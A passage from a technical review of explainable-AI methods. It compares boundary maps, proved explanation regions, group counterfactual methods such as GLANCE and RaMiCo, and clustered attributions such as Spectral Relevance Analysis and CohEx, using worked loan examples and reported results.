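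Logistic regression should need only one box, because the normal to its decision boundary is the same everywhere. With three features, one box and its weights take nine numbers, which gives a compactness of 0.111. The actual scores were 0.037 and 0.050, which correspond to 27 and 20 numbers. E-Map probably divided the box because of noise in the estimated vectors, as one would expect from the tolerance formula.

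### What ten students could read from the maps

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the maps with MUSE, a method that summarizes a classifier as a list of if-then rules. They recruited ten students who had taken at least one machine learning course and showed them explanations of two XGBoost classifiers, one that predicted heart disease and one that predicted divorce. The students had to predict the classifier's answer for a given case and name the main features for part of the input space, such as people over 30.

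Accuracy was 8.5% higher with the rules on the first task and 46% higher with the maps on the second. The paper gives only these relative differences, not the accuracies themselves, and with ten participants the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. The formats also suit different tasks, since a rule names a class, while a map lists feature weights, which nearly answer the second task's question.

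Seven of the ten students found the maps more informative, but only three found them easier to understand. All ten expected the maps to stay more compact than the rules as the number of features grows. But each box needs two limits per feature, and Chowdhury and colleagues consider the maps better suited to data with few features.

### LIME as the correct answer

Both informativeness and the students' second task use LIME's explanations as the correct answers. This is an odd choice, because Chowdhury and colleagues designed E-Map partly to avoid LIME's dependence on sampling. E-Map scores lower when it finds the true direction of the boundary and LIME misses it because of poor sampling. High informativeness therefore shows that the maps agree with LIME. The fidelity scores are better evidence that the maps describe the classifier, because they compare predictions directly.

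Fidelity has a different weakness because its test points are drawn uniformly from the box. A uniform draw is as likely to pick a 30-year-old with a cholesterol level of 550 as a 55-year-old with a level of 240, but real patients cluster in a small part of the box. E-Map also weights its averages by volume, which suits a test that gives equal volumes equal importance. A test on held-out patients would show whether the maps work for the people a doctor sees, but the paper does not include one.

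### Regions with a proof

E-Map estimates a region's feature weights from its corners and cannot guarantee anything about the points inside. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for computing a region in which a neural network provably gives the same answer everywhere. The explanation is a condition on the features, without feature weights. This method needs the network's internal weights, whereas E-Map works with any classifier that returns a class.

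It starts from one input $s$ with predicted class $c$ and writes three sets of formulas. The first fixes every feature at its value in $s$. The second describes the network's arithmetic and the permitted range of each feature, and the third requires the network to predict a class other than $c$. A solver (a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together) proves that these cannot all be true.

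Craig interpolation then uses the proof to replace the first set with a looser condition $I$ that still produces the contradiction. Since $I$ may mention only what the first set shares with the other two, it involves only the input features. For every input $x$ within the permitted ranges,

$$x = s \ \Rightarrow\ I(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the network predicts } c.$$

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, illustrate the idea with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

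$$h_1 = \max(2x_1 + x_3,\ 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1 - x_3,\ 0)$$

The network predicts class 1 when $h_1 \ge 4h_2$. One valid explanation for class 1 is $x_1 + x_3 \ge 4$. Since $x_2$ is at most 4, this condition makes $x_2 - x_1 - x_3$ zero or negative, so $h_2$ is 0 and the network must predict class 1.

This region fills half of the input space. An older type of explanation allows only a separate interval for each feature, such as $x_1$ between 1 and 4 with $x_3$ between 3 and 4. That box fills 19% of the space. It cannot express that a low $x_1$ is fine as long as $x_3$ is high enough, and E-Map's boxes have the same limitation. Proved regions for both classes also show where the boundary is, because it must lie in the space left between them.

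### Proved regions in real networks

Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on three networks. The first predicts heart-attack risk from 13 inputs and has one hidden layer of 50 units. Its data come from the same 303 patients as E-Map's test. Chowdhury and colleagues count 14 features in that test, probably because they include the diagnosis. The second network sorts people into seven obesity levels from 15 inputs and has hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. The third recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has 200 hidden units. An explanation typically took 0.04 seconds for the first network, 0.3 seconds for the second and 10 seconds for the third.

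For the heart network, they compared their method with two older ones. One keeps some features fixed at the patient's values and lets the rest vary freely, and the other widens the fixed values into intervals.

| Explanation | Features allowed to vary | Inequalities and equations | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some features fixed | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
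| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

Labbaf and colleagues wrote the interval method themselves because the published version was for decision trees. They also limited how many times it could try to widen an interval. The two kinds of region usually overlapped without either containing the other.

A list of 51 inequalities is hard to read. Removing the unnecessary ones left an average of 4 to 6 for the three main versions of the method, but took 8 to 17 seconds per patient. For the two larger networks, the full simplification did not finish within the two-hour limit for each dataset.

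Letting only two features vary and plotting the region also makes the result easier to read. One such plot showed a high predicted risk of a heart attack at higher ages and lower blood pressures. The proof guarantees that the network behaves this way with that patient's other values held fixed, but it does not show that low blood pressure is dangerous.

The regions also have small volumes. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, estimated these volumes by drawing random points from the heart network's input space. They compared three versions of the method. On average, a region filled 0.35% of the space with the version that gives the largest regions and 0.00077% with the version that gives the smallest. With 13 features, a region can be wide despite its small volume, since a box that spans 65% of every feature's range fills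 only about 0.4% of the space. But each region explains the surroundings of one patient, so describing the whole classifier would take many regions. Labbaf and colleagues leave identifying the reasons for misclassification across clusters of inputs to future work.

Deeper networks were the main obstacle, because each ReLU unit can be on or off and the solver may have to consider many combinations. In experiments by Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), reported in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, the original method never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. They sped it up by fixing units in the state they have at the starting input and adding the conditions for those states to the explanation, which preserves the guarantee. One version first uses an adversarial attack to find a nearby input on the other side of the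 boundary, then fixes only the units that have the same state at both inputs.

With these changes, Kolárik and colleagues could explain networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units for images and up to 8 for medical data, although some versions still ran out of time on the deeper image networks. Fixing the units did not shrink the regions. In heart networks with one to four layers, the regions found with every unit fixed contained all those found with none fixed. However, the formulas can take up megabytes, so readers need a plot or a representative point to understand them.

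Proofs for much larger networks remain slow. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), which uses a different method, reports about an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even when they were trained to make proofs easier.

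## Grouping the changes that reverse a decision

The feature weights of a region show a refused applicant which features matter nearby, but not how much they would have to change. An action, the vector from an input to its counterfactual, includes that amount. Under the loan rule, applicants at (2, 5) and (0, 5) both have to cross the income edge, where the normal is (1, 0), but the first needs the action (+1, 0) and the second needs (+3, 0). A search for actions can also rule out changes that people cannot make, such as becoming younger. Groups of actions therefore depend on how far people are from the boundary and what they can change, as well as on the boundary's direction.

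### One action for three applicants

Suppose the bank refuses applicants at (2, 5), (5, 1) and (2, 1). Their shortest actions are (+1, 0), (0, +1) and (+1, +1). The average of these actions, (+0.67, +0.67), gets nobody approved, because it moves the applicants to (2.67, 5.67), (5.67, 1.67) and (2.67, 1.67), where each still fails at least one requirement.

The single action (+1, +1) gets all three applicants approved. If the size of an action is the sum of its changes, this action has size 2 for each applicant. Their own actions would have sizes 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33. The shared action is larger than this average because it includes changes that two of the applicants do not need.

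Kavouras and colleagues judge a set of actions $C$ by its size, its effectiveness and its average cost. If $X$ is the set of refused inputs and $X_C$ contains those that at least one action in $C$ gets approved, then

$$\text{eff}(C) = \frac{|X_C|}{|X|}, \qquad \text{avc}(C) = \frac{1}{|X_C|}\sum_{x \in X_C} \text{rc}(C, x)$$

Here $\text{rc}(C, x)$ is the cost of the cheapest action in $C$ that works for $x$. The three applicants show how the measures pull against each other:

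| Actions | Size | Effectiveness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| (+1, +1) | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| (+1, 0), (0, +1) | 2 | 67% | 1 |
| (+1, 0), (+1, +1) | 2 | 100% | 1.67 |
| All three | 3 | 100% | 1.33 |

The average cost leaves out anyone who is still refused, so a set can have a low average because it only helps people near the boundary. Adding an action can raise or lower the average. Adding (+1, +1) to the set in the third row raises it from 1 to 1.33, because the set now reaches the applicant who needs the largest change. Adding (0, +1) to the set in the fourth row lowers it from 1.67 to 1.33.

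Kavouras and colleagues prove that choosing the best set is NP-hard, even when the possible actions come from a given finite list and cost is ignored.

Becker, Burkart and colleagues made an earlier attempt to widen the scope of counterfactuals in *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*. Their framework avoids the compromise by finding a separate counterfactual for each person. It first maps the feature space by halving a box along every feature, classifying random points in each part, and dividing the parts with mixed classes again. To explain a prediction, it searches neighbouring parts for one with a different class, then uses bisection to find a closer counterfactual.

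For a classifier trained on Titanic passenger data, the most detailed map took 11,934 seconds to build. Each counterfactual then took 0.02 seconds to find, compared with 3.78 seconds using the search by Wachter and colleagues, but was further from the input (a distance of 1.22 against 0.75). Each extra feature doubles the number of parts each box is split into, and Becker and colleagues consider the framework impractical beyond about 12 to 15 features. The framework's global explanations are two-dimensional slices of the map and a few representative cases, not a short list of shared actions.

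### How GLANCE forms its groups

GLANCE produces such a list. The version that Kavouras and colleagues published in March 2026 works as follows:

1. Divide the refused inputs into many small groups by position, for instance with k-means.
2. Generate several different actions that get the centre of each group approved.
3. Merge the two groups with the smallest sum of two distances, one between their centres and one between their average actions. The merged group keeps the actions of both.
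4. Repeat step 3 until the chosen number of groups remains.
5. For each group, choose the action that gets the most members approved.

Suppose each of the three applicants starts as a separate group with only their shortest action, and the user asks for two groups. With straight-line distances, the sums are:

| Pair | Between applicants | Between actions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) and (5, 1) | 5 | 1.41 | 6.41 |
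| (2, 5) and (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 1) and (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

GLANCE merges the applicants at (5, 1) and (2, 1) into one group. Of that group's actions, (0, +1) works for one applicant and (+1, +1) works for both, so GLANCE chooses (+1, +1). The other group keeps (+1, 0). These two actions are the set in the fourth row of the earlier table, and no other pair gets everyone approved at a lower average cost.

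The last step chooses among actions that already work for someone, so it avoids the useless average of (+0.67, +0.67). The merging does use averages, which can hide differences. A group with the actions (+2, 0) and (0, +2) has the same average as a group with only (+1, +1). The sum of the distances is also unweighted, so the distance with the larger numbers has more influence. In the example, position alone would have led to the same merge.

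The best shared action for a group may not be the shortest action for any of its members. For just the applicants at (2, 5) and (5, 1), the shortest action that works for both is (+1, +1), although a smaller change would be enough for either one alone. GLANCE can find this action only if step 2 generates it, so each group starts with several different actions. In the experiments, these came from DiCE, a program that changes features at random until the class changes.

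Choosing actions by effectiveness can favor higher-cost ones. Kavouras and colleagues note that GLANCE would choose an action that works for everyone at an average cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98% at a cost of 1. Once the list is complete, though, people can choose the lowest-cost action that works for them, even if it comes from another group.

The list does not state whom each action is for. An earlier version of the paper included a second algorithm, T-GLANCE, which divides people with a decision tree on features that the user selects and gives each branch one action. A reader can then look up their own action, as in the regions of E-Map. (The formula for choosing a split subtracts the effectiveness after the split from the effectiveness before it, which would favour harmful splits, so its sign is probably a mistake.)

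### GLANCE compared with other methods

The experiments used five datasets, and for each one Kavouras and colleagues trained a neural network, a logistic regression and an XGBoost classifier. COMPAS concerns the risk of reoffending, Adult concerns income, and the other three concern credit. Each method could return four actions. Numerical features were split into ten equal bins, and moving by the width of one bin cost 1, as did changing a category. These are GLANCE's results, averaged over five splits of the data:

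| Dataset | Cases | Features | Neural network | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,161 | 13 | 100%, cost 4.60 | 100%, cost 1.04 | 99.9%, cost 4.90 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 6 | 100%, cost 2.34 | 100%, cost 2.33 | 99.5%, cost 2.96 |
| Default Credit | 30,000 | 23 | 100%, cost 1.20 | 100%, cost 1.05 | 98.1%, cost 3.68 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 95.3%, cost 1.25 | 100%, cost 1.21 | 100%, cost 1.06 |
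| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | 99.9%, cost 11.24 | 100%, cost 1.55 | 98.9%, cost 19.99 |

Logistic regression is an easy case because its boundary is flat. A single action works for everyone if it points across the boundary and is long enough, provided the features can change that far. The XGBoost classifier for HELOC, which predicts whether homeowners will repay a line of credit, was much harder. Its four actions worked for nearly everyone, but people had to change their features by about 20 bin widths in total.

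GLANCE's rivals were Fast AReS, which produces rules; CET, which assigns actions with a decision tree; Group-CF, which finds shared counterfactuals; and two versions of GLOBE-CE. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both effectiveness and average cost and better on one of them. GLANCE dominated its rival in 41 of 72 comparisons and was narrowly dominated in one. CET produced no result for the Adult data within 20 hours, which removed three comparisons.

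In the other 30 comparisons, one method was more effective and the other had lower costs. Fourteen of these involve Fast AReS, whose actions had an average cost of just over 1 but worked for only 6% to 75% of people. When Kavouras and colleagues lowered GLANCE's effectiveness to match that of the competing methods, its costs fell below theirs.

The limit of four actions particularly handicapped GLOBE-CE, which looks for a shared direction and lets each person move a different distance along it. Kavouras and colleagues count every distance as a separate action. Without the limit, GLOBE-CE returned an average of 322 actions for the Adult neural network and reversed the decision for everyone at an average cost of 1.24, compared with 4.60 for GLANCE's four actions. GLANCE was therefore better at producing a short list of fixed actions, but a direction with individual distances can have a lower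 cost and is closer to a normal vector.

In one study, 55 participants, mostly PhD students and machine learning researchers, ranked three results. Three actions from GLANCE received 473 points, the full output of GLOBE-CE (58 to 526 actions) received 277, and three actions from GLOBE-CE received 241. Participants preferred the short list from GLANCE even though the full output of GLOBE-CE was more effective and required smaller changes. The study measured preferences, so it provides no evidence that the actions helped people understand or predict the classifier.

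### Individual, group and global changes in one calculation

GLANCE divides people into groups before it generates any actions, and the later merging depends on those first groups. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, find the groups and the changes together. Each group has a shared direction $d_g$, and each person $n$ has their own distance $k_n$:

$$x_n' = x_n + k_n\, d_g$$

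With a single group, this gives a global explanation, and with one group per person, it gives individual counterfactuals. For anything in between, the method starts with as many directions as people and uses gradients to minimise

$$\text{distance} + 10^5\, V + 10^4\,(P + S + G) + 10\, D$$

$V$ penalizes changes that fail to reach the desired class by a set margin. $P$ penalizes counterfactuals where the desired class has little data. A second neural network estimates the density of that class's data across the feature space, and the penalty applies below the 25th percentile of density among the training cases. $S$ discourages dividing a person between groups, $G$ discourages having many groups, and $D$ discourages groups with similar directions.

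With the plausibility penalty, the length and direction of an action depend on where approved applicants usually are as well as on the boundary. For the applicant at (2, 1), the nearest counterfactual is (3, 2). If most approved applicants have incomes near 5 and savings near 4, few are close to (3, 2), so the penalty moves the counterfactual further into the approved region.

An experiment on HELOC with logistic regression shows a similar effect. As the number of groups rose from 2 to 10, the average distance stayed between 0.37 and 0.40, while a measure of plausibility rose from 0.51 to 0.65. The extra groups helped people reach more typical counterfactuals. They did not reflect different normals, because the boundary is flat.

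Furman and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with 2 to 64 features. For a neural network trained on HELOC, they compared it with GLANCE and two other group methods, EA and T-CREx:

| Method | Groups | Class changed | Distance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | 17 | 100% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| GLANCE | 10 | 95% | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| EA | 4.6 | 100% | 1.90 | −0.02 |
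| T-CREx | 27 | 94% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The plausibility score comes from an isolation forest, which measures how hard it is to separate a case from the rest of the data. Higher scores are better. The new method halved GLANCE's distance, but it used more groups and let each person move a different distance, whereas GLANCE's actions have a fixed length. T-CREx appears to be better still on distance and plausibility. However, its average distance is less than half that of an individual search in the same paper (0.16). This is surprising for shared changes, so the distances may not be comparable.

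The method needs a classifier with gradients, so it would not work for XGBoost. It also cannot handle categorical features, so it would not work for most of those in German Credit.

### Rules that change one feature at a time

A third approach keeps each change as simple as possible. *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) introduces RaMiCo, which compares pairs of cases from different classes. It copies one feature value at a time from the second case to the first and records every copy that changes the class. It then groups the records by starting class, new class and feature, and averages the old and new values. Three records in which age changes from 30 to 35, 32 to 38 and 28 to 33 become the rule that raising age from about 30 to about 35.3 changes the class from 0 to 1.

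The pairs come from three searches: a boundary search that picks cases close to the other class, one that picks typical members of each class, and one that picks cases at random. On the five datasets tested, over 30% of the rules from each search were missing from another. For Adult, the boundary search missed 73.1% of the rules from random pairs. But two rules for the same feature count as different if their value ranges do not overlap, and random pairs are usually further apart, so many of the extra rules may describe larger changes to the same features.

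RaMiCo copies one value at a time, so it misses reversals that require changing several values together. For example, the refused applicant at (2, 1) needs both more income and more savings and therefore produces no record, while the refused applicants at (2, 5) and (5, 1) can each produce one.

Averaging can also produce a rule that applies to nobody. If the bank approves applicants aged 25 to 65, and half of the records change age from 20 to 40 and half from 70 to 40, the averaged rule changes age from 45 to 40, although the bank already approves 45-year-olds. Gagliardi and colleagues report the spread of the values with each rule and advise users to divide the records again if the spread is too large. Grouping the actions themselves would separate +20 from −30, which BoXoR-C cannot do because its lists omit the signs.

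To explain a single input, RaMiCo finds the nearest recorded cases and combines their rules, so a local explanation can involve changing several features at once. Gagliardi and colleagues checked how often the combined changes produced the predicted class. They call this fidelity, but it is closer to effectiveness, because it measures whether changing the inputs works rather than how well the rules predict the classifier's answers. RaMiCo averaged 73.7% across two classifiers and five datasets, compared with 70.2% for rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the classifier and 61.3% for an older method called LORE. The decision tree's rules did better than RaMiCo in four of the ten tests. On data about customers leaving a telephone company, RaMiCo's changes worked less than half the time, at about 45% for one classifier and just under 50% for the other.

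Another test compared the rules with decision trees whose structure was known. With the largest number of pairs, the rules matched 77% to 94% of the branches' final tests on three small datasets, but only 39% on Adult and 46% on the telephone data.

### What actions show about the classifier

Anyone with access to the classifier can easily check an action by applying it to an input and seeing whether the class changes, without treating another explanation method as the correct answer. An action also gives the size and sign of each change, which people need if they want a different decision.

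A list of actions describes the classifier only partially. The action (+1, +1) gets all three applicants approved, but it does not show that the thresholds are 3 and 2, or that the applicant at (2, 5) does not need more savings. GLANCE's lists also cover only refused people, so they do not show which changes would turn an approval into a refusal.

The choice of cost function can remove a feature from the explanation even though the classifier uses it. Suppose a bank approves applicants when $0.6 \times \text{income} + 0.4 \times \text{savings}$ is at least 3. If cost is the sum of the changes, every rejected applicant's lowest-cost action raises only income, because each unit of income adds more to the score. Savings never appear, although they make up 40% of the weight. If the cost function counts each unit of income twice as heavily as a unit of savings, the lowest-cost actions raise only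 savings. If cost is straight-line distance, they raise both.

Limits on what people can change have a similar effect. In their HELOC example, Furman and colleagues allowed changes to only five of the 23 features and fixed the direction of change for four of them. The method produced six groups of changes. Some mainly increased the number of accounts in good standing, and others reduced revolving debt. These groups may suit a borrower who wants advice, but they could not include the other 18 features, however much those features affected the decision. Becker and colleagues suggest leaving protected attributes out when dividing the feature space, which would save time and keep those attributes unchanged in every counterfactual.

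Treating sex as unchangeable can hide discrimination. Suppose a bank requires an income of 3 from men and 4 from women. If sex cannot change, a man with an income of 2.5 and a woman with an income of 3.5 both need the action +0.5, so they could end up in the same group, and sex appears nowhere in the explanation. If sex can change, the woman has another counterfactual in which she is a man with the same income. This isn't useful as advice, but it reveals that the income requirement depends on sex. Comparing the increases needed by men and women with the same income can also reveal this, even when sex stays fixed. At an income of 2, a man needs +1 and a woman needs +2.

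## How boundary summaries compare with local explanations and averages

Boundary summaries, SHAP and LIME can weigh the same features differently even when all are computed correctly. One reason is that SHAP and LIME usually explain a classifier's score, while a boundary summary explains its decisions.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and on a second feature, $z$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to income. The score is $0.1 + 0.2z$ for incomes below 3 and $0.7 + 0.2z$ otherwise. The bank approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and half the applicants have incomes of 3 or more.

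The average score is 0.5. Income moves an applicant's score up or down by 0.3, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.3. The SHAP value of $z$ is $0.2(z - 0.5)$, which has a mean absolute value of 0.05. A global SHAP ranking therefore gives $z$ a seventh of the total weight.

But refused applicants score between 0.1 and 0.3 and approved ones between 0.7 and 0.9, so $z$ never changes a decision. The boundary is the line income = 3, whose normal is (1, 0) everywhere, so a boundary summary gives $z$ no weight.

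SHAP can explain the decision instead, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0. Income then gets 0.5 or −0.5 and $z$ gets 0, as in the boundary summary. The two methods can still disagree, as they do under the loan rule with two requirements. There, SHAP values for the decision average 1/4 for each feature, which doesn't show that the boundary has two separate edges.

These are the results for one refused applicant, with an income of 2 and a $z$ of 0.9:

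| Explanation | Income | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, score | −0.3 | +0.08 |
| SHAP, decision | −0.5 | 0 |
| Narrow linear fit, score | 0 | 0.2 |
| Narrow linear fit, decision | 0 | 0 |
| Normal at the nearest boundary point | 1 | 0 |

Someone who wants to know why the bank refused this applicant, or what would change its answer, needs an explanation of the decision. An explanation of the score is better for a lender who ranks applicants by score or may later move the threshold. If the bank raised the threshold to 0.8, for example, applicants with incomes of at least 3 would also need a $z$ of at least 0.5. The SHAP values for the score show that $z$ has some influence, but a boundary summary for the old threshold does not.

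### Fitting a linear model near the boundary

The narrow linear fits in the table explain the refusal worst. Everyone close to this applicant also has an income below 3, so their scores vary only with $z$ and all of them are refused.

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found that a linear model fitted to samples centred on a prediction can misrepresent the nearby boundary, and that adjusting the sampling does not fully solve this. Their method uses growing spheres to find the nearest boundary point and centres the samples there. For the refused applicant, samples around (3, 0.9) include both approvals and refusals, and income alone separates them. ABLE later applied the same principle by fitting its linear model to points on both sides of the boundary.

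A wider fit around the prediction can also reach the boundary, but the result depends on the width. When Amoukou and Brunel used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the German Credit data, halving the width of the neighbourhood changed the sign of a fifth of the coefficients.

A fit centred on the boundary does not show how far an input is from it. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) gives an example in which SHAP and LIME assign a feature the same absolute weight at every distance from the boundary. The paper proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares an input with similar inputs instead of the whole population, so that the feature's weight falls as the input moves away from the boundary. In the bank example, applicants with incomes of 2.9 and 0 both get an ordinary SHAP value of −0.3 for income. They also have the same normal, (1, 0), so a boundary summary distinguishes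 them only if it includes their actions, +0.1 and +3.

### Clustering heatmaps of ordinary predictions

A grouped global explanation does not have to use boundary points. One can compute an attribution for each input in a dataset and cluster those instead. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, did this for image classifiers with a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis:

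1. Compute a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the classifier and divides it among the pixels.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
3. Group them with spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and separates groups that have few links between them.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues of the matrix of links. A large gap suggests well-separated groups for a person to inspect.

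They tested the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising image patches. The images of horses fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two it relied on a source tag in the corner, which appears on about a fifth of the horse images. One of these two groups held upright images and the other wide ones, probably because the tag sits in a different part of the heatmap in each. Clustering can therefore split a single strategy into two groups.

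Removing the tag weakened the prediction of "horse", and adding it to a photograph of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Clustering had picked out the tag as suspicious, and the counterfactual test confirmed that it could change the decision. The test matters because the heatmaps divide up the score, so, like SHAP values for the bank's score, they can give weight to a feature that never changes the answer.

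The method also found a problem that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. A neural network was recognising some aeroplanes by the padding added to make their photographs square. This padding usually continued a plain blue sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

These case studies don't measure how well the groups predict the classifier's answers. But they use whole photographs, while most boundary summaries have been tested on small tables. Clustering ordinary predictions also avoids the noisy or mixed images that a boundary search in pixel space produces. The method is still in use. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) describe tools for running it and browsing the results, and report that researchers have used them to find systematic biases in image classifiers.

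### Clustering rankings of features

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) clusters attributions of tabular data. Its method, Global Attribution Mapping, takes the absolute value of each feature's weight and scales the weights to add up to 1. It then groups the results with k-medoids, so each group's explanation is the attribution of a real input. Like a boundary summary, it also reports each group's size.

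The distance between two attributions $\pi$ and $\sigma$ depends on the order in which they rank the features. One of the two versions is

$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, I_{ij}, \qquad w_i = \pi_i \sigma_i,$$

where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the attributions rank features $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders and 0 otherwise. Attributions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have a distance of 0 because both rank the first feature higher.

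The weights can make the distance smaller for pairs that differ more. The distance between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) is $0.24 \times 0.24 = 0.058$, but it is only 0.003 between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95), which differ far more. It is 0 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the formula could not separate the two edges of the loan rule. The other version, based on squared differences in rank, also gives 0 for this pair. LIME's estimates are rarely exactly zero, which may be why the problem did not show up in the experiments.

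The main test used artificial data with two features, A and B, and two equally common kinds of input. For one kind, both features lie between 0 and 2, and the class depends only on whether A is above 1. For the other, both lie between 3 and 5, and the class depends only on whether B is above 4. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a small neural network that was right 99% of the time and explained 2,000 test inputs:

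| Data and local method | Group centred on A | Group centred on B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind, LIME | 953 inputs, weight 0.93 on A | 1,047 inputs, weight 0.95 on B |
| Half of each kind, integrated gradients | 610 inputs, weight 0.89 on A | 1,390 inputs, weight 0.99 on B |
| Three-quarters of the A kind, LIME | 1,436 inputs, weight 0.94 on A | 564 inputs, weight 0.87 on B |

With LIME, the group sizes are close to the correct values, which are 1,000 and 1,000 for the balanced data and 1,500 and 500 for the unbalanced data. With integrated gradients, the sizes are far off, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that those attributions were extremely sensitive to the choice of baseline. Group sizes from this approach therefore depend on the local method, just as the sizes in a boundary summary depend on the search.

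The groups added less on a dataset of poisonous and edible mushrooms. Clustering 1,000 attributions from DeepLIFT, which compares each input with a reference input, gave three groups that shared on average eight of their ten most important features.

In one of two small user studies on credit data, 55 online workers saw a bar chart of feature weights and had to remove the three least important features, which were random noise. They picked the right ones 94% of the time, which mainly shows that people can read such a chart. In the other study, 55 credit modelling practitioners were almost evenly divided between preferring Global Attribution Mapping, preferring SP-LIME and having no preference.

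### Recomputing attributions inside each group

A local attribution can depend on inputs outside the group to which it is assigned. SHAP compares each input with a reference population, and LIME may sample beyond the group's borders. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, address this by recomputing the attributions for each group:

1. Choose $k$ inputs at random as centres, and assign every other input to its nearest centre in feature space.
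2. Recompute each input's attribution using only the data in its group.
3. Average the attributions in each group and measure how far the members are from the average.
4. Add or remove centres to reduce this spread, then return to step 2. Stop when the spread no longer falls.
5. Repeat the whole search from other random centres and keep the best result.

The method groups boundary points by their position in feature space and uses their attributions to judge how good the grouping is. Each group therefore covers a connected region, and a new input is easy to assign to a group.

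Under the loan rule, suppose half of the applicants meet the income requirement and, independently, half meet the savings requirement. For an applicant who fails only the income requirement, SHAP computed over all applicants gives −3/8 for income and +1/8 for savings. Within the group that meets the savings requirement, half are approved and savings make no difference, so the recomputed values are −1/2 for income and 0 for savings. This matches the direction of the income edge. In a group where nobody meets the savings requirement, the bank refuses everyone, so both features get 0. The recomputed attributions are therefore informative only for groups that the boundary passes through.

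Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on artificial patient data with LIME, on hourly bicycle rentals with SHAP, and on handwritten digits with DeepLIFT. They compared it with VINE, which clusters attributions without regard to position; REPID, which divides the inputs with a tree; and a version of CohEx that does not recompute attributions. To measure locality, they randomly altered the model's outputs outside a group and recorded how much the group's explanation changed, with lower values being better. They also ran each method repeatedly and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the groups agreed between runs.

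| Method | Change, patients | Change, bicycles | Change, digits | Agreement, patients | Agreement, bicycles | Agreement, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CohEx | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Without recomputing | 0.016 | 3.19 | 0.013 | 37% | 39% | 32% |
| REPID | 0.030 | 2.53 | 0.053 | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| VINE | 0.027 | 3.60 | 0.053 | 42% | 80% | 81% |

CohEx was clearly best on locality, although it was designed for that. Its groups were much less repeatable than REPID's for bicycles and digits, because it starts from random centres and changes them by trial and error. A user who ran it twice could see quite different groups, each with an explanation that fits its own members.

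In the patient data, the classifier was a small decision tree that used age and family history. Only CohEx found a group in which family history mattered more. The boundary there does depend mainly on family history, so attributions of ordinary predictions can recover the boundary's local direction, at least with two features. Meng and colleagues introduce the example with a boundary measure, the smallest change in each feature that alters the prediction, but their experiments use LIME.

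### Crediting features that are inactive nearby

Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, a regional method that clusters inputs by how much the prediction worsens without each feature. They argue that LIME and local Shapley values are unreliable because both can credit irrelevant features, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact.

A feature counts as irrelevant to an input here if the function doesn't use it at that input, even if the function uses it elsewhere. Their function, for example, switches between two pairs of features depending on the sign of feature 6, so the pair not in use at an input is irrelevant to that input. By their formula, a feature that the function never uses gets a Shapley value of 0. The feature $z$, which SHAP gives weight to in the bank example, is not irrelevant in this sense, because it affects every applicant's score.

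Their main experiment used three artificial functions and measured how often each method's highest-ranked features were the ones active at that input:

| Function | R-LOCO | SHAP | LIME | One global average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, two regions | 97% | 41% | 53% | 50% |
| Second, two regions | 86% | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| Third, four regions | 67% | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The low scores for SHAP are surprising. For the first function, when feature 6 is negative, the exact Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are 3/4 of those features' own values, and those of features 3 and 4 are 1/4 of theirs. The inactive features, 3 and 4, therefore usually get less credit than the active ones. If feature 6 is left out of the ranking, as Amoukou and Brunel describe, the top two features should be the active ones about 80% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 41%. R-LOCO's 97% would still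 be better, but by a much smaller margin.

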